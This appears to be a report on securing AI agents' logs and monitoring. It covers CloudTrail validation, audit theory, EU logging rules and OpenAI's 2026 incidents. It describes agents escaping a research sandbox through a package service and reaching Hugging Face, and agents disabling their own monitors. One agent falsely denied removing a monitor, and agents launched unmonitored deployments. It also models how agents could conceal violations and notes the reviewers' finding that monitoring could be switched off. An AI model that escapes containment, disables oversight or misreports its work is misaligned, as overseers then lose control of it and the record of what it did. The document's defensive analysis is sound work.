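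Stopping logging altogether leaves more evidence, because CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including the request to stop. An investigator can then see who or what made the request, but not what happened afterwards.

The retailer's agent should not have permission to stop or delete a trail, turn off its validation or change the bucket's access policy, just as it cannot use other administrative interfaces. The access policy is included because a faulty one can prevent digests from arriving. CloudTrail tries to redeliver them once somebody fixes the policy, but they may arrive out of order, so the chain can look broken for a while even though nobody has tampered with it. Staff who have seen several of these false alarms may be slow to react to real tampering.

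Customers also have to check the log files against the digests themselves, because turning on validation only makes CloudTrail produce the digests. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the console turns validation on by default for new trails, but customers who create a trail from the command line have to enable it. A company might therefore collect signed digests for years without ever checking its logs against them.

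The command that performs the check detects changed or deleted log files and digests, but AWS warns that it covers only log files listed in a digest. It would not detect a fake log file added to the folder, so an investigator should work from the files listed in the digests rather than from everything in the folder. If the company has moved its logs, she will need her own software, because the command checks files only in their original location.

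### Trust in whoever runs the log

CloudTrail's customers have to trust Amazon, which runs the log and holds the signing keys. That is reasonable for a retailer worried about its own agent, since the agent has no access to those keys, but not for an investigator who suspects Amazon.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that if a company keeps its AI agents' records on systems it controls, outsiders still have to trust the company, even though a log that accepts only additions may reveal tampering. The paper proposes storing hashes of selected records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties copy and no single party can quietly rewrite. It acknowledges that trusted timestamping services and public transparency logs may provide similar protection under different assumptions.

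*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds and measures a system of this type. The system links an agent's events in a hash chain and groups them in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets somebody verify one entry without seeing the rest. It also puts checkpoints on a blockchain. It is designed to add less than a millisecond per event. Checkpoints are sent separately from the agent's work so that the agent doesn't wait for the blockchain, but events since the last checkpoint have less protection.

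A blockchain seems excessive for most of the cases in earlier sections. For an agent on a developer's laptop, a log server that cannot be administered from the laptop removes most of the danger. Anchoring the log outside the company becomes worthwhile when an accurate record could hurt the company itself, such as after an agent has damaged someone else's systems.

### Completeness, integrity, confidentiality and availability

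Hash chains and signatures provide integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the log. People often mean only this when they call a log secure, but a useful log needs three other properties, which require different measures.

**Completeness** means that the log contains every event it should. A hash chain cannot show this, because an event that never reached the log leaves no gap in the hashes. If the assistant had paid the £70 refund through a route that bypassed the logger, the chain would run from £32 to £15 to £48 and pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault in its office software assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that could leave the assistant's access to a file out of the audit log.

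An empty digest shows a customer that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given hour, but not that nothing happened. By default, a trail records administrative actions and leaves out most reads and writes of individual stored files, so an agent could copy a customer database from a bucket without appearing in such a trail.

Developers can improve completeness by making every request to the tool pass through the recorder. If the refund tool accepts requests only from a proxy that logs them first, the assistant cannot pay an unlogged refund. Developers can also compare the log with an independent source, such as the bank's list of the retailer's payments. If the bank lists four refunds and the log lists three, the retailer knows that one is missing, even if every hash is correct. These comparisons are tedious, but they are the best evidence of completeness that most companies can get, and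 they could have exposed the missing records in Jing's log.

**Confidentiality** means only authorized people can read the log. It conflicts with completeness because a fuller record contains more of what customers typed. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts event contents by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time, so an auditor can read the entry for a disputed refund without reading the conversations around it.

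Publishing only hashes is safer than publishing the entries, but it can still reveal short ones. If the retailer published the hash of a refund amount on its own, a stranger could hash all 10,000 amounts from £0.01 to £100.00 and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keep that number private.

**Availability** means people can read the log when they need it. A digest can prove that somebody deleted yesterday's log file but cannot restore it. AWS suggests a bucket setting that requires a second login factor to permanently delete a file. A copy in another account adds protection, including if an agent with broad permissions deletes the whole bucket by mistake.

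It is hard to decide what an agent should do when it cannot reach the log. If it stops, anyone who can interrupt the log server can also stop the agent, and the retailer's customers wait for their refunds. If it carries on, an agent or an outsider who wants to act unrecorded only has to cause an outage. The retailer could decide separately for each tool, letting order look-ups continue during an outage while refunds wait. Azure SRE Agent's deallocation of a virtual machine was the kind of action that should have waited.

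### METR's advice on observability tools

Rein (2026) argues for taking these protections more seriously in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published in October 2026 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Rein notes that agents in recent incidents pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved, including breaking into other companies' systems. The agents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made the behaviour much easier to notice. Current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do.

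That evidence helps only while the agent cannot interfere with it. Rein recommends that developers who treat an agent as a possible adversary also treat its transcripts, reasoning and other output as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display this material as "security-critical infrastructure".

Protecting logs includes protecting how they are displayed, which is easy to overlook. A company might store every entry on a separate server with signed checkpoints, then show the entries to staff in a web page that interprets formatting codes in the text. An agent's output could contain codes that hide part of an entry from the reviewer, even though the stored entry is accurate. The viewer should therefore show such codes as plain characters. Many companies also have a model summarise long transcripts, and text in a transcript can mislead that model just as planted text in OpenClaw's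 logs could mislead an agent.

The advice burdens developers, who build observability tools for convenience and change them often. An engineer who wants to add a field to the transcript viewer won't welcome a security review. Companies can limit the burden by putting the strict controls on a small recorder that rarely changes and letting engineers experiment freely with viewers that can only read from it. The viewers would still need to handle untrusted text carefully, but a fault in one could not damage the record.

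### Audits and concealment in theory

Reading more logs may not catch more misconduct if agents respond by hiding it better. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines this problem with an economic model. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its predictions come from assumptions about how agents respond to incentives, not from experiments on agents.

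In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history. The developer audits at random and imposes a sanction when an audit finds a violation. With an AI system, the sanction can be part of the training objective, so the developer can make it larger than the reward for the task.

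A simplified version of the condition shows why the evidence matters so much. Let g be the agent's gain from the violation, k the cost of concealing it, d the chance that an audit still detects it after concealment, and S the sanction. The agent has no reason to violate if the probability of an audit, p, satisfies

p ≥ (g − k) / (d × S)

for every method of concealment available to it.

Suppose the agent gains 10 from a violation and the sanction is 1,000. Without concealment, an audit always detects the violation, so auditing 1 per cent of sessions is enough to deter it. If the agent can give up 2 of that gain to reduce an audit's chance of detection to a tenth, the developer has to audit 8 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 8 per cent of sessions. If the agent can give up 2 to erase the evidence completely, the chance of detection, d, is zero, and the agent keeps a net gain of 8 however often the developer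 audits and however severe the sanction is.

Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent when the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether it faces an audit, and the developer can increase the sanction beyond the loss of the task's reward. Keeping logs under another account helps protect the evidence, and keeping the selection of sessions for audit out of the agent's reach helps prevent it from learning whether it will be audited. If the agent can use resources to discover the selection, audits must stay above a minimum frequency however large the sanction is, so a policy of rare audits and severe sanctions is most vulnerable to an agent that tries to find out which sessions will be audited.

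In the model, stronger auditing deters some violations, but it also leads an agent that still finds a violation worthwhile to conceal it more thoroughly. As auditing increases, the developer can therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining violations, and those violations can do more harm to other people. If a company doubles its audits and sees fewer alarms, it cannot tell from that alone whether its agents are behaving better or hiding more.

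When an agent can erase evidence with little effort, the developer has to change something other than the audits or the sanction. Gans and Holden suggest making violations less rewarding, for instance by giving an agent credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution. They also suggest making concealment more burdensome for the agent or removing ways to do it. Taking away the agent's write access to the log removes one of those ways. Making concealment more burdensome may be difficult, because an agent that hides its actions using the developer's computing power may give up nothing of its own.

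The paper applies the model to the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, where some agents worked out how to make a command record appear to show different actions. Evidence of the main violation survived these attempts. The paper attributes the failures to other causes: the agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, and the developer had fixed the grader in advance, which made the grader worth investigating.

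The largest uncertainty is whether real agents weigh gains against sanctions in this way. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated sanction may not change which action an agent prefers. A model trained with heavy penalties might learn a general habit of staying within its limits, or it might learn to avoid only the violations that its training detected. The case for protecting the log depends less on the theory, since an investigator needs an accurate record even when the agent made an honest mistake.

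### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The retailer's customer-service assistant probably falls outside this class, as does an ordinary coding assistant. Three articles contain the main duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
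|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or put their name on it | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works |
| 19 | Providers | They must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control, for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

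Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can change the retention period. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 also requires the logs to include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the result.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amending law had entered into force. Under that law, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

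None of the three articles requires providers to protect logs from the system that generates them, and none mentions hash chains, separate accounts or outside checkpoints. Article 15 has a general cybersecurity requirement, but it mainly addresses unauthorised third parties who try to alter how a system behaves. An agent that edits its own record while doing a task its user gave it is not obviously a third party.

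A regulator could reasonably argue that a log the system can rewrite fails Article 12's purpose, since nobody could rely on it to identify a risk. A company can avoid this argument by keeping the logs under an account that the agent cannot use. It should also check how long it keeps them, because if the only record is a local transcript kept for 30 days, that record would fall five months short of the minimum.

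## OpenAI's research systems: changes after the July 2026 incident

OpenAI trains and tests its models in a research environment where agents have working computers but should not be able to reach anything beyond their task. In July 2026, some agents escaped this environment. The company's technical report, published in August, explains which barriers failed, what engineers changed, and how staff handled the alerts in the weeks before the escape.

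### The environment before the incident

According to OpenAI's report, each run had its own isolated containers, in which an agent could use a shell, run Python and install software packages. OpenAI controlled the network from outside the containers, so an agent could not lift its network limits by changing settings inside them. Some workloads (jobs running in the environment) had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache.

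OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public package sites directly, so it ran a shared package service that fetched packages for them. Many workloads used the same credential for this service, so, as with Ray's shared token, OpenAI couldn't tell from the credential which workload had sent a request.

The package service was a deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It had permission to contact the internet and acted on requests from containers that did not. During cybersecurity evaluations, agents gained administrator rights over the package service and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

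### Two attempts to repair the package service

OpenAI first repaired the service after heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July. Engineers removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the faulty functions they had found and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were reaching the internet through the rebuilt service.

In a second, more drastic repair, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to the package service, starting on 20 July, and later removed the service from the environment.

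The first repair blocked one way to call the service's administrative functions. But agents could still send requests to the service, and the service could still contact the internet, so one more unknown fault was enough to let agents reach the internet through it. Removing the service eliminated all its functions and any undiscovered faults. Apple similarly left the shell out of its PCC servers.

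Because agents still need packages and data, OpenAI now lets high-risk workloads use a cached internet service when a specific task requires it. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services these workloads can reach. Any replacement that contacts the internet for an agent could also become a confused deputy, using its own access to do something the agent isn't allowed to do.

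### What each repair withholds

OpenAI's August plan adds several other controls. Some concern the control plane, the part of a cloud system that creates, configures and deletes resources.

| Repair | Administrative channel it withholds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared credential | Package-service functions that required the credential | Agents have no other way to call them |
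| Removing the package service | All of the service's functions | Its replacement is not another way out |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | The host machine's administrative functions | The software that separates virtual machines has no usable fault |
| Two independent network layers | Management interfaces on other systems | One fault cannot open both layers |
| Controls on network changes | Firewall and gateway settings, and functions that create new outbound paths | No account within the agent's reach can change these controls |
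| Monitoring of identity and control-plane activity | None, but it can show when an agent uses one | The agent can't alter the monitoring, and somebody responds |
| Shutdown tools for responders | The power to stop or continue a run, which stays with staff | The tools find every affected workload, and staff decide in time |

OpenAI had made the first three changes, at least in the affected environment, by the time it published the report. It also lists the others under "Changes made", but describes some, including the shutdown tools, as still in progress. In a separate August update, OpenAI wrote that many workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the new standard.

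The sandbox change matters because containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel, so a fault in the kernel can give code in a container control of the whole machine. Each virtual machine has its own kernel. During the July response, OpenAI required virtual-machine sandboxes for every workload in the affected environment. Its longer-term plan requires them only for "high-risk or untrusted" model code, so someone has to classify the code correctly. That may be difficult, since one agent that tried to get around its network limits in May was doing an ordinary spreadsheet task and had run into links it couldn't open.

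The two network layers are at the sandbox and at the cluster, the larger group of machines. Suppose each layer has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a usable gap in a given month. If the gaps are independent, the chance of both layers having one is

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400.

If there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a single mistake that opens both layers, such as an engineer copying the same faulty rule into each, the chance that both are open rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1 in 80. Most of the risk then comes from the shared mistake, so a third layer built from the same rules would add very little protection. OpenAI wants the layers to be independent for this reason, but an outsider can't judge from the report how independent they are.

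The controls on network changes are more basic, because a firewall gives little protection if the workload behind it can edit its rules. They cover creating new network paths as well as editing existing ones, a distinction that Cursor's rule about settings files did not make. During the July response, OpenAI also blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to a group of machines.

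### The alerts in May, June and July

On 27 June, before the breach, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the activity continued until the outage a week later.

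A different team had noticed the messages, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message exchange or its significance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. Developers had twice obtained the right information through their debugging channel, but it didn't reach the people who could have kept the evaluations switched off.

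Tracing the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation identified the source of the activity, but did not establish whether the agents were still within the limits of the test. Responders may have thought the trace settled the matter because such evaluations are supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

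An alert on 19 July about unusual use of the package service's accounts uncovered the incident, which supports OpenAI's decision to monitor identity activity more widely. But the alert came six days after the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, and the first steps to stop the evaluations came about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI has since connected its misalignment monitors to a paging system and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

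The rule could still fail if it is triggered too often. If responders get twenty false pages a week, and each pause delays a research team by half a day, they will feel pressure to find a harmless explanation before the 30 minutes are up. An hour is also long enough for agents to try thousands of things. OpenAI is therefore working on software that would automatically end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond. It also plans to specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

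In September, OpenAI gave employees a way to report odd model behavior. The company's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how it tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. Employees can flag an incident, and safety and alignment teams investigate before deciding whether to publish it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The team that saw the messages in May would now have an obvious place to report them, but a process for investigating and publishing cases does not by itself stop a run.

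### Literalness or evasion

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing internal coding work had weakened monitoring that they were able to edit.

OpenAI is considering two explanations. The first is that the agents took their instructions too literally and tried too hard to finish the job. The Standard quotes the company as saying that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this "benign" over-persistence. The second is that the models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify doing so.

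The published facts don't settle whether the agents were trying to evade monitoring. Both considered whether to preserve it, so they hadn't overlooked it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that one of them later told its user, wrongly, that it had not removed the monitor. The denial fits evasion somewhat better, but models also misreport their work when they have nothing obvious to hide, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's model did when it falsely claimed to have run tests. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

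The company plans to investigate with paired evaluations, repeated runs from the same starting point, and measurements of the models' internal activity. In a paired evaluation, for example, an agent at the retailer could be told to "send no messages" while repairing one of two programs, which are identical except that one sends safety alerts and the other sends delivery notices. If the agent switches off both kinds of message equally often, it is probably taking the instruction too literally. If it switches off the safety alerts in 30 runs out of 100 and the delivery notices in only 5, literalness can't explain the difference.

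The answer will affect how OpenAI trains its models and how hard it should expect them to search for other gaps. Either way, agents should not be able to edit their own monitors.

The response to these cases also shows a limit of the August rules. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and no system stopped either run automatically. Both cases happened less than six weeks after OpenAI published its plan.

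### Monitors inside a program and on the platform

An agent assigned to edit a program's code can remove a monitor built into that code, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did with its log markers. Developers might add an automated test that fails if the monitor is missing, but the agent can usually edit the test too.

Platform-level monitoring runs in a service that the agent uses but cannot change. OpenAI monitors Codex this way, inside the service that handles requests to the model, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. An agent needs the model to decide on each step, so the monitor can follow its work no matter what the agent does to the files on its machine. It is easier to run evaluations without monitoring, because OpenAI does not require it for weaker models and the software must therefore be able to run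 without it.

This does not cover the programs that an agent starts. OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. A platform could extend L3M's limit on child agents' authority to include monitoring, and refuse to start a workload that would be monitored less closely than the agent requesting it.

OpenAI already required Auto-Review, in which a second model checks an agent's actions, for all internal use of Codex. Since the incident, it has specifically instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. The new instructions may help, but the reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for each category of workload. The platform will automatically terminate workloads that don't meet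 this requirement.

Customers who build agents on OpenAI's models can get platform-level monitoring too. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that coverage depends on how a customer's program sends its requests:

| Type of request | Monitored | Can stop the conversation automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a supported way of preserving the conversation's context | Yes | Yes |
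| Responses API, without one | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, although other safety checks apply | No |

The customer's program therefore still partly controls the monitoring. If a coding agent updated the retailer's assistant by copying an older program that uses Chat Completions, the assistant would lose its monitoring coverage even though nobody had edited a monitor. The retailer could prevent this by sending all requests through a proxy that the agent cannot change and that accepts only the covered request type.

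The monitoring also runs alongside the agent's work and doesn't check each action in advance. If the retailer's assistant pays a refund and the system stops the conversation four seconds later, the customer keeps the money. OpenAI advises its customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Someone also has to investigate the alerts, which give at most a general category of concern. Even if an alert shows that OpenAI has registered a block, a member of staff needs to check that the retailer's own software has stopped.

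These monitors are also limited because they rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, shows a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's safety overview says that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The fall may well reflect better behaviour, but if the flags depended on readable reasoning, some of it could come from Astra's reasoning being harder to read.

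### OpenAI's claims and the outside review

Most of the evidence that the repairs work comes from OpenAI. Its strongest claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which did not run on the July evaluations, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could test this directly because it had the incident's records. But it had also used the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the test is better evidence that they can detect a known incident than that they would detect a new one. A page also does not guarantee a response, as the June alert showed.

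OpenAI also reports that its production harness and instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and that Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. These experiments, which OpenAI describes as preliminary, tested safeguards that its customers already had. The results are a good argument for using those safeguards in research where possible, but the experiments didn't test the new sandboxes or network layers.

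The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to check its monitoring, and they published a summary on 22 October. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They also estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring.

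These findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so they do not assess the August repairs. They do show that an agent could turn off monitoring in July, which is the same weakness that was behind the October cases. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers have not verified the patches, and that OpenAI received the full 61-page report and could redact sensitive information from the public summary.
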